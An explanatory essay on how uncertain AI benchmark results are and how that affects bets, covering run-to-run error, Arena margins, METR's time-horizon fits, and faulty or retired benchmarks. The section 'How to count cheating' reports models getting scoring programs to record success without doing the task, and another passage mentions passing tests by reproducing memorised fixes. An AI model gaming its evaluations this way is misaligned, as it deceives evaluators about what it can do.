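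Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this limit for 16 models. They gave each model 99 recent programming problems with two versions of the instructions, and ran each version five times. Unlimited repetition would narrow the range around the score by 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that would benefit most. Repetition can't help more than this because about 80% of problems came out the same way in all five runs. For the median model, differences between attempts made up about a quarter of the variance, so the run-to-run error was half of what the formula gives, rather than 70%.

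Temperature, which was set to 0.3 for most of the models, may explain part of the difference from Wang's rule. On one coding test, Wang found that most of the variation came from differences between attempts when the temperature was 0.8 and from differences between tasks when it was 0.2, while the total variation stayed the same. Together, the two results suggest that a score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified has a run-to-run error of about 0.9 to 1.2 points.

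Testers can easily miscalculate the error when they repeat a test. If the system in the example does five runs of the same 500 tasks, the error for tasks of this kind in general is still 1.8 points, because there are only 500 different tasks. The error for the average on these particular 500 tasks is only 0.4 points. Treating the runs as 2,500 separate tasks gives 0.9 points, which is too small for the first purpose and too large for the second. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in their own data, where the pooled error was about half as large as it should be for new problems and twice as large as it should be for the fixed set.

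### Who is paid and what the score shows

Which of these errors matters depends on whether the question is about the benchmark's fixed set of tasks or all similar tasks. NIST calls a system's performance on the test questions "benchmark accuracy" and its performance on all similar questions "generalized accuracy". The usual formula gives a valid range for generalized accuracy but too wide a range for benchmark accuracy.

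Most bets are on a benchmark's fixed set of tasks, so the payout doesn't depend on other tasks the designers might have chosen. The choice of tasks mainly affects what the score shows about ability in general. Run-to-run variation can change the payout, because the published score comes from particular runs.

Suppose Ana bets that some system will reach 80% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of June, and Ben bets that none will. The best system gets one run before the deadline and solves 395 tasks, or 79.0%. Ben wins by one point, or five tasks.

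Suppose the run-to-run error is 1.2 points. Two runs of the same system then typically differ by 1.2 × √2, or 1.7 points. If the first run is all anyone knows about the system, a second run has a nearly 30% chance of scoring at least a point higher. Ana could therefore have won the bet on a rerun of the same system, with the same tasks and harness.

Ben's win is also weak evidence about whether AI systems can solve 80% of software problems like these. The standard error for that question is 1.8 points, so a score of 79% is quite compatible with a true rate of 81%. The system might have reached 80% on another 500 tasks, but that doesn't affect whether Ben should be paid.

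Ana and Ben could reduce the role of luck by betting on the average of ten runs. The run-to-run error would fall from 1.2 points to 0.4, and the payout would depend mostly on how well the system does on the 500 tasks. The error in estimating how well it does on similar tasks would fall only from 1.8 points to about 1.4. They would have to specify the average, since the best of ten runs would tend to overstate the system's performance.

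If people bet on a test before its tasks exist, the choice of tasks can decide who is paid. The AIME, a mathematics competition, sets 15 new problems for each paper. For a system that solves 80% of such problems, the standard error on one paper is about 10 percentage points. The outcome of a bet on next year's paper depends partly on which problems the examiners choose and partly on random variation in the system's answers from run to run.

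### Comparing two systems task by task

For bets on which of two systems will score higher, the relevant error is the error in the difference between their scores. If the two scores have independent errors *a* and *b*, this error is √(*a*² + *b*²). Two systems that each score about 80% on different sets of 500 tasks have errors of 1.8 points each, so the error in the difference is 2.5 points.

If both systems take the same test, this figure is usually too large. Hard tasks tend to be hard for both systems, so an unlucky choice of tasks lowers both scores and affects the gap much less. The variance of a task-by-task, or "paired", comparison is the sum of the two separate variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how much the systems succeed and fail on the same tasks.

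Only the tasks on which the systems disagree matter. Suppose one system solves 400 of 500 tasks and the other solves 410. If they disagree on 80 tasks, the second system solves 45 of these and the first solves 35. If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the two counts would typically differ by √80, or about 9, so a difference of 10 is unremarkable. If the systems disagree on only 20 tasks, the second solves 15 and the first solves 5. The typical difference is now √20, or about 4.5, and a gap as large as 10 would happen by chance less than one time in 20. The scores are 80% and 82% in both cases, so you can't tell the cases apart from the published percentages alone.

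Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests, using paired comparisons. For most pairs, with one run per model, the error in the difference between the two scores was about the same as the formula gives for a single score. For scores around 80% on SWE-bench Verified, that error is 1.8 points instead of 2.5, the same as in the case with 80 disagreements.

Repeated runs help much more in a paired comparison of two models than they do for a single score. Pairing removes most of the variation between tasks, leaving mainly variation between attempts, which averaging can reduce. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, at scores of about 50%. With separate error bars, the gap between two models must be about 11 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers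 it to between 2 and 4.

This is compatible with the modest gains that Zhou and colleagues found from repetition, since their limit applies to one model's score on its own. But pairing doesn't make small tests decisive. Zhou and colleagues compared models that were neighbours on their leaderboard, task by task and with five runs each, and couldn't separate 12 of the 15 pairs.

Halving the gap between two scores quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a two-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs, and a one-point gain about 36. These figures fit a run-to-run error of 1.5 points, with an 80% chance of detecting a real gain and a 5% chance of a false alarm. A bettor comparing two leaderboard scores often has only one run for each.

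### Luck in training

Rerunning a test can't show whether the developer was lucky in training, because every run uses the same trained model. Measuring that luck requires training several models the same way, which is far too expensive for the largest ones.

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 small models, each with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Ten differed only in their random starting values, and the other ten only in the order of their training data. They also tested checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training. When a benchmark's scores varied more across the finished models, they also tended to vary more across a model's last checkpoints. Accuracy on ARC Challenge, a test of science questions, varied by up to 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints, so a developer who stopped training slightly earlier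 or later could have released a model with a different score.

Heineman and colleagues also tried to predict the scores of a model with 13 billion parameters from those of smaller ones. Their predictions tended to be worse on benchmarks where the larger model's score varied more between checkpoints. The correlation across 30 tests was 0.65, so this variation accounted for only part of the error. The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters, and the leading systems may vary by a different amount.

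Luck in training makes a model's score harder to predict for someone betting before the release. After the release, the effect of that luck is a real property of the model and adds to the scatter around the trend rather than to measurement noise.

### Ratings from votes

Arena's ratings come from users' votes rather than a fixed set of tasks, so their error depends mainly on the number of votes. If two models are evenly matched, the standard error of a model's share of wins over *n* votes is √(0.25/*n*), or 0.76 percentage points for 4,273 votes. One rating point corresponds to about 0.14 percentage points of that share, so the standard error is 5.3 rating points and the 95% margin is about ±10.

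That is the margin Arena published for its leading text model in a late-2026 ranking:

| Place | Company | Rating | Votes | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1,526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Google | 1,522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Meta | 1,511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Anthropic | 1,507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |

The four-point gap between the top two models has a standard error of about 5.7 points. Based on the votes alone, there is about a one in four chance that the second model is better. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 and its Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. If the margins were the same, even this seven-point lead would be within the margin of error.

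Arena calculates a model's possible ranks from the margins. Its best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole range lies above its own. Its worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above its lower limit. The leader's lower limit is 1,516, and the upper limits of the next two models are 1,527 and 1,517, so its worst possible rank is third.

This method is cautious. The leader's range overlaps with that of Meta's model by a single point, but the 15-point gap between their scores is two and a half times its standard error. Voting error alone would rarely produce a gap that large between equally good models. Overlapping ranges therefore don't show that a lead is due to chance. As with percentages, the gap has to be compared with its own standard error.

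First place can also change without any change in the models. The leader in the table has about a fifth as many votes as the model in second place, so its rating is less certain. By the time it has as many votes as the second model has now, its rating will typically have moved by 4 or 5 points. If the second model's rating stays at 1,522, the leader has about a one in five chance of ending up below it. The outcome of a bet settled by a single reading at noon on a particular day can therefore depend on how many people have voted by then.

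Scores for new models are especially uncertain because they are based on few votes. In another Arena ranking, the leader scored 1,564 ± 25 from only 605 votes, and the second model scored 1,545 ± 12. The 19-point lead was only 1.3 times its standard error, so it could be noise even though it is much larger than a four-point lead.

According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site gives more weight to less frequent comparisons so that models with few votes have a fair influence on the ratings. This also widens the margins and produces more ties. A version of the ranking that leaves out tied votes has the top two at 1,550 ± 13 and 1,547 ± 7. Wang points out that a rating combines a model's results against all its opponents and so loses some of the precision of a direct comparison between two models.

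A bet on companies, like Polymarket's monthly contract, wouldn't be affected if the top two models in the table swapped places, because both are Google's. Meta's model would have to pass both. It is 11 points behind the second, with a standard error of about 4, so on these figures there is less than a 1% chance that it is actually better than that model. The bigger risk to a bet on Google is that a rival releases a new model before the deadline.

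## How uncertain a time-horizon estimate is

METR's time horizons have much larger margins of error than percentage scores or Arena ratings. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A main author of the original time-horizon paper said on METR's website that they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. A bet that it was above five hours would lose at 3.5 and win at 6.5.

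Some of this error also affects percentage scores, because METR has a limited number of tasks and models get lucky on some of them. The rest comes from converting passes and failures into hours of human work.

### From human times to a curve

METR first measures how long each task takes a person by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and timing them. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, the professionals earned extra for speed or success. They failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours.

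A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. If nobody has completed the task, a researcher estimates its length.

The model then attempts every task, typically eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

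For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success *p* to the task's length *t*. METR's formula is equivalent to

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

The fit estimates two numbers, *h* and *β*. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the model's chance of success is one half. The slope, *β*, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On a task twice as long as the horizon, a model with a slope of 1 succeeds a third of the time, and a model with a slope of 2 succeeds a fifth of the time. The chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of task length.

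METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the model's passes and failures most probable. It weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a single task, rather than 16 times.

The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate:

horizon at success rate *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a slope *β* of about 0.6, so a 50% horizon *h* of 12 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes.

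### A small worked fit

A hypothetical suite has 20 tasks that take people one hour, 20 that take four hours and 20 that take 16 hours. A model attempts each task once and solves 16 of the one-hour tasks, 10 of the four-hour tasks and 4 of the 16-hour tasks. A curve with *h* = 4 hours and *β* = 1 predicts success rates of 80%, 50% and 20%, which match these results exactly. The 80% horizon is 4 × 1/4 = 1 hour.

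Now suppose the model solves two more of the longest tasks. No curve of this shape matches all three results, so the fit has to compromise:

| Task length | First result | Fitted rate | Second result | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16 of 20 | 80% | 16 of 20 | 78% |
| 4 hours | 10 of 20 | 50% | 10 of 20 | 54% |
| 16 hours | 4 of 20 | 20% | 6 of 20 | 28% |
| **50% horizon** | | 4.0 hours | | 4.9 hours |
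| **80% horizon** | | 60 minutes | | 52 minutes |

Two extra successes raise the 50% horizon by 22% but lower the 80% horizon, even though the model did no worse on any task. This happens because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't rise at the long end without becoming flatter everywhere. The paper's author points out this weakness on METR's site and would prefer a more flexible curve, but says the suite has too few tasks to fit one. A bet on an 80% horizon is therefore partly a bet on how the model does at tasks far longer than that horizon.

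### How METR calculates the interval

METR calculates the interval with a resampling method called the bootstrap. A program draws task families at random from the suite, with replacement, so some come up more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task, then fits a new curve to get a horizon. The program repeats this many times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the horizons. For the first result in the example, the interval would be roughly 2 to 7 hours if the 60 tasks were unrelated.

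The interval shows how much the estimated horizon might have differed if METR had built a different suite of the same kind. As with percentage scores, it therefore overstates the risk that a rerun on the same tasks would change who wins a bet.

METR's change of testing software in early 2026 gives some idea of that smaller risk. METR moved from its own program, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed, and compared five models on the original tasks in both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, o3's fell from 94 to 78, and Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. These changes combine luck with any real effect of the software, and METR found that o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. All the changes are far smaller than the intervals, and the top of Opus 4.5's interval was about 12 times the bottom. But Opus 4.5's fall of 7% would still reverse the result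 of a bet on whether its horizon exceeds 280 minutes.

### Why the leading models have the widest intervals

In the worked fit, the 16-hour tasks constrain the far end of the curve. If the suite had no tasks longer than four hours, the model's horizon would be at the upper end of the suite's task lengths, where leading models' horizons tend to be. The next table shows how the horizon estimate changes if the model is lucky or unlucky on the four-hour tasks but still solves 16 of the one-hour tasks and, where the suite includes them, 4 of the 16-hour tasks.

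| Four-hour tasks solved | Horizon with the 16-hour tasks | Horizon without them |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 2.8 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 10 of 20 | 4.0 hours | 4.0 hours |
| 14 of 20 | 5.7 hours | 35 hours |

A model with a 50% chance of completing each four-hour task would do at least this well or this badly about 12% of the time. If the benchmark has no longer tasks, bad luck lowers the model's estimated time horizon by less than two hours, while good luck raises it by 31 hours. With good luck, the success rate falls so little between the one-hour and four-hour tasks that the fitted curve doesn't cross 50% until far beyond the longest task.

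Critics of the original suite pointed out that only 14 of its tasks took people between one and four hours, the range in which the horizons of o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5 all fell. A success rate of about 50% on 14 separate tasks has a standard error of 13 percentage points. With a slope of 1, that corresponds to a factor of 1.7 in the horizon, so these tasks alone would give a 95% margin of about a factor of three in each direction. The shorter and longer tasks narrow the margin, and METR's published intervals for those three models are closer to a factor of two.

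The paper's author accepts much of this criticism. Writing for METR, the author says the team chose quality over quantity because making tasks and timing people on them is very expensive. About 170 tasks were enough at first, but the lack of tasks longer than two hours was "now becoming a problem". The author's main defence is that the paper was meant to estimate the long-run trend, not the exact horizon of any one model. That is a good answer for someone studying six years of progress, but it doesn't help someone betting on the next record. The author also sees little sense in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, but many bets depend on differences of that size.

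### What Time Horizon 1.1 changed

Time Horizon 1.1 has 73 new tasks and more than twice as many long tasks as the original suite. METR also removed 15 tasks and changed 53, then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives five of them in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets. Some of the original figures differ by a minute or two from those in the betting dispute described earlier.

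| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The added long tasks narrowed the interval most for Opus 4.5, whose upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. GPT-5's interval didn't narrow in the same way and still spans a factor of about four.

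The estimates also moved. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, so a bet that it had passed three hours would lose on the old suite and win on the new one. The new estimate for this version of GPT-4 is just below its old interval. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty because it chose tasks without rigid criteria.

The new suite has more long tasks, but it also relies more on estimates of how long they take people. METR had measured human times for 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in the original suite, and for 5 of 31 in the new one. The narrower interval for Opus 4.5 doesn't reflect the uncertainty in these estimates, because the bootstrap never varies the task lengths.

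The leading models soon reached the limit of what this suite could measure too. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and its upper limit is more than twice the length of the longest task. Lee explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little evidence of where the model would start to fail. David Rein of METR warned readers that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

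METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026 but gave only a minimum horizon of 16 hours. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. The minimum settles bets on thresholds up to 16 hours, but not higher ones. According to Naam, the model's 80% horizon was about 4 hours, which is well within the range of the suite's tasks.

### The March 2026 correction

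A horizon near the edge of the suite depends heavily on the slope of the curve, and for a year METR's program made the slopes slightly too shallow. The program was meant to find the values of *h* and *β* that made the results most probable, but it also subtracted a penalty equal to *β*², which made the fitted curves flatter. Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularisation, to stop a model from fitting noise, but METR concluded that this one was a mistake and, on 3 March 2026, made it too small to have any practical effect.

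A flatter curve raises the estimated horizon of a strong model and lowers that of a weak one. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the results determine the upper part of its curve. If the curve falls more slowly from there, it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Most tasks are longer than a weak model's horizon, so a flatter curve crosses 50% at a shorter length. The mistake had flattened the curves, and correcting it had the largest effect on recent models, whose horizons fell by up to 20%.

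In the same note, METR tested other reasonable ways to do the analysis, mostly on Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon. The common-slope figure in this table is calculated from METR's percentages, and the other figures are METR's own.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected model | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| The same slope for every model | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
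| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the correction for task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row seems backwards, because extra successes shorten the model's horizon. With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1, the curve predicts that a model will fail a one-minute task about once in 720 attempts. Real models fail easy tasks more often than that. With a slope of 0.6, the predicted failure rate is about one in 50, so a flatter curve fits the failures much better. The flatter curve also crosses 50% at a longer task length, and the suite has few long tasks to prevent this. A few careless failures on very short tasks can therefore add hours to the horizon.

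METR also tested each kind of curve by removing one family of tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the others and predicting the model's results on the missing family. The version with the same slope for every model made the best predictions. This makes 8 hours at least as easy to defend as 12 as an estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon, though it doesn't prove that the lower figure is closer to the truth. The choice of curve could have decided a bet on a threshold of 10 hours.

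The reduction from 12 hours to 7 in the private-task row comes from a handful of tasks. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, including all five in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 did much better on these than Opus 4.5, and on one it succeeded in every attempt while Opus 4.5 never succeeded. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is good at this kind of problem, rather than that it saw the public tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

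### Errors in the human times

In its note, METR expresses less confidence in how it treated errors in the task lengths than in any other choice in the analysis. When several people had solved the same task, about 80% of their individual times were within a factor of three of its estimated true length. Researchers' estimates were less accurate, with 80% within a factor of four. If researchers estimate that a task takes 16 hours, there is about a one in five chance that it really takes less than 4 hours or more than 64.

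These errors add random variation to the horizon and can also bias it upward. The tasks with the longest estimated times are likely to include many overestimates, because a large overestimate can put a shorter task in that group. If a model solves a "20-hour" task that really takes eight, METR gives it credit for 20 hours of work.

Nobody can remove the errors in the task lengths, so METR added more random error, recorded how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. This gave the figure of 7 hours 38 minutes for Opus 4.6, but the method is very uncertain. When METR added about as much error as the lengths already contain, the horizon rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%. A simpler check, which treats every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent models' 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%.

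However, METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates task lengths, which pushes its horizon estimates down. If two people finish a task in three hours and a third is still stuck after eight, METR uses only the first two times, which probably makes the task look shorter than it is. METR left failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's length. ErnestScribbler found that counting them would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

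If the two corrections could be multiplied, they would nearly cancel. Reducing a 12-hour horizon by 30% for errors in task lengths gives 8.4 hours, and increasing that by 28% to 47% gives 10.8 to 12.3 hours. So although most of METR's alternative analyses lower the horizon, a bettor shouldn't assume the true figure is lower than the published one.

ErnestScribbler found that including uncertainty about human times widens the intervals by a surprisingly small 14%. The choice of tasks still adds more uncertainty, and METR also considers it the largest source.

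### Why shared errors blur the level more than the trend

If every task-length estimate were 30% too high, every model's horizon would also be 30% too high, but the doubling time would stay the same.

Some of the error from the choice of tasks is also shared between models. If the suite happens to contain many problems that suit language models, all their estimated horizons will be higher. If two models' estimates each had a margin of a factor of two and their errors were unrelated, the margin on the ratio between them would be a factor of 2.7. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would be only about 1.5. The paper's author says that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the individual estimates, but METR resamples each model separately, so readers can't tell from its published intervals how much more precise they are.

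Even errors that models don't share matter less over a long period. GPT-2 had a time horizon of about two seconds in 2019, and Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours in 2025, about 13 doublings. If the Opus 4.5 estimate were twice its true value, the error would be one doubling out of 13. In a one-year bet on whether the record will quadruple, the same error would be one of the two doublings expected.

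This protection fails when an error affects long tasks more than short ones. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, pointed out that most long tasks have no measured human times. If METR's estimates for them are too high, only the recent models' time horizons are overestimated, and progress seems to have accelerated more than it has. METR may also have given harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility ErnestScribbler was unable to test. Those people would have finished faster, making the long tasks look shorter than they are and recent progress look slower than it was.

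### The November 2026 update

By late 2026, measuring the leading models required harder tests than Time Horizon 1.1. Early in the year, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra had suspected that her colleagues at METR might struggle to make similar software tasks that could still measure AI agents in December. METR's update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, uses a suite called TH2, which combines the original tasks with the longer and more open-ended ones mentioned earlier.

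*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of the tasks was still doubling every few months. The work-week figure is rounded and second-hand, but it is close to Benjamin Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours, which Naam reports. Todd based his estimate on Anthropic's internal index of model capabilities rather than on tests using METR's tasks.

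A 40-hour horizon is longer than any task in Time Horizon 1.1, so an estimate of that size depends on the new tasks and on how well METR judged their lengths. Adding many such tasks would average out random errors in the judged lengths, but it wouldn't correct a general tendency to guess too high or too low.

The figure also doesn't cover all kinds of work. Newsroom America reported that the steady growth was in tasks where a computer can check the answer. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, but this training is harder when success is difficult to define or slow to confirm. On one of METR's judgement tasks, scoring philosophical arguments, models did worse than people.

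If METR's longest official estimate at the end of 2026 were 40 hours, the Manifold market would resolve every threshold using that figure, however large its error. METR's intervals have usually extended about a factor of two in each direction, and further for the leading models. Even a factor of two would give a range of 20 to 80 hours.

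## Errors that more data does not remove

Testing a model on more tasks would narrow a range like that but wouldn't remove a systematic error, such as a wrong answer key. Such errors can change who wins a bet if testers correct the test, or run or score it differently, after the two sides agree on terms.

### Faulty tasks

FrontierMath is a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems in four tiers of difficulty. A typical problem would take a specialist several hours. The AI system submits a short program that returns its answer and gets a point if that answer matches the stored one.

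Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, had reviewers recheck a random sample of problems, and they found errors in about 1 in 20. Rechecking a larger sample in the same way would probably have produced a more precise 5%. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. When Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June, the share was 42%. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives these numbers:

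| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Suppose two people bet in April on whether any system would score above 50% on Tier 4 by the end of June. The best system has 20 of the 50 problems marked correct, or 40%. In June, Epoch removes seven problems that the system had failed and corrects 12 others. Five of the system's answers to those 12 had been marked wrong but were right, so its score is now 25 out of 43, or 58%. "No" wins on the original version and "yes" on the corrected one, although the system's answers are the same.

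Bets on rank are safer than bets on scores. According to Epoch's posts, collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the correction raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. Anyone who compared April's 40% with July's 58% would mistake 18 points of correction for progress. Epoch also rescored a selection of older models, so people can measure growth on one version of the test.

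SWE-bench Verified had a similar fault, but OpenAI called for the benchmark to be retired, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of these (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct fixes. If those tests rejected every correct fix except the original programmer's, a system that fixed all 500 problems in its own way would score 83.6%.

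Suppose the record is 80.9% and two people bet on whether any system will reach 90%. On the full set, "no" could win however good systems become. If the testers drop the 82 faulty problems and the record-holder had solved none of them, its score rises to 97% and "yes" wins immediately. A system could also pass a faulty test by reproducing the original fix from memory, and OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A score well above 84% might therefore be due to memorized fixes rather than better problem-solving.

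Bettors face a different problem when a benchmark is retired. Lee notes that AI companies have stopped reporting scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic subjects. If a bet depends on scores that companies publish, "no" can win simply because nobody runs the test any more.

### Two harnesses on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing the text the model works from. Chance alone would not produce a 37-point gap, so further runs would not close it.

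A bet on whether any system would pass 85% by the end of September would resolve "no" on the first score and "yes" on the second. Specifying "the score ARC Prize publishes" wouldn't settle it, because ARC Prize published both. The foundation treats the Standard figure as the like-for-like one, which makes sense for comparing companies, but someone who wants to know what a customer could get out of Astra might reasonably prefer the other.

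Companies can also raise scores by running more copies of a model. GPT-5.6's "ultra" setting coordinates four agents in parallel, and OpenAI reports that parallel agents got better results in less time than a single agent on three benchmarks. In an older case, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 11% on FrontierMath in Epoch's own run, well below other scores in circulation. *Don't over update on FrontierMath results* couldn't determine whether extra computing, tools, scaffolding or a majority vote over many answers explained the difference, and doubted that the public had any way to get the higher performance.

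In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that much of the recent advance probably comes from tools and harnesses rather than larger models. This is a stronger objection to a bet on whether larger models will keep improving than to a bet on what AI systems can do, since people use the systems with their tools.

### How to count cheating

A model cheats on a task when it gets the scoring program to record a success without doing the work, for instance by finding the stored answer. In June 2026, METR reported that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Another way of counting cheating gave 71 hours. METR didn't regard these figures as robust.

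The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, while the top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which reflects the limited number of tasks, was about 13 times the bottom. A bet that Sol's horizon exceeds 50 hours loses at 11.3 hours and wins at 71 or 270. In the Manifold market for 2026, 71 hours would have been enough for "yes" on all eighteen thresholds. At 11.3 hours, Claude Mythos Preview would have kept the record, with 16 hours or more.

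It's hard to say how to score an attempt in which the model cheats. Counting it as a failure is accurate in that the model didn't do the task, but the model might have been able to do it honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out such attempts can also bias the result. If the model cheats mostly when a task is too hard for it, the remaining long tasks will tend to be the ones it finds easy. Giving the model more tasks wouldn't resolve this, because it would probably cheat on some of those too.

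### When a test runs out of room

Even a benchmark with no faulty tasks measures less as scores approach 100%. Many statistical models of tests assume an S-shaped curve like this one:

score = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the system's ability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the score is 50%. Each further unit of ability then adds fewer points:

| Ability above difficulty | Score | Gain |
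|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | |
| 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points |
| 4 | 98% | 3 points |

The random error also shrinks near the top, but more slowly than the gains do. On a test with 500 tasks, the first gain is about ten standard errors and the last is about three, so the same improvement is much harder to distinguish from noise near the top.

Errors in a benchmark's questions can limit scores enough to make a bet unwinnable. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a system can't score much above 93% without cheating. Lee reports MMLU scores of 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Someone who bet in 2024 that the record would rise another five points by the end of 2026 needed a score of 93.7%, and would have lost however fast AI improved.

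If 93.5% is the highest possible score, GPT-4 was 7.1 points short of it, GPT-4o 4.8 and GPT-4.1 3.3. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each closed about a third of the remaining gap, which looks more like steady progress than the slowdown suggested by their gains of 2.3 and 1.5 points.

A time horizon has no fixed maximum, so when METR's suite saturates, the estimates become erratic instead of bunching together. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours at the time, but Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed it to 8 or 20. The outcome of a bet with a 12-hour threshold could have depended on that one task. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take the job.

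### Why old index scores can change

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of this because new benchmarks can take over as old ones saturate. It uses the curve above but multiplies *C* − *D* by a number, *a*, that is specific to each benchmark. The larger *a* is, the more a small difference in ability changes the benchmark score. Epoch estimates abilities, difficulties and values of *a* together, so a new result can change a model's index score even if nobody has retested that model.

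Suppose one system scores 50% on a benchmark and another scores 88%. If *a* is 1, the second system is two units more able. Later, other models take this benchmark and several others, and small gains on the others go with large gains on this one. Epoch's fit therefore raises *a* to 2, and the same two scores now imply a gap of only one unit.

Scores also depend on the choice of scale. Gregory Lewis, who has written a critique of AI capability measures, points out that GPT-5 first scored 2.7 on Epoch's index and now scores 150 because Epoch changed how it sets the scale. A change that large is obvious, but smaller revisions are easier to mistake for progress. Lewis also notes that the index uses about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and that a typical model has taken only a minority of the tests. Because the models have so few results in common, new results can shift old estimates.

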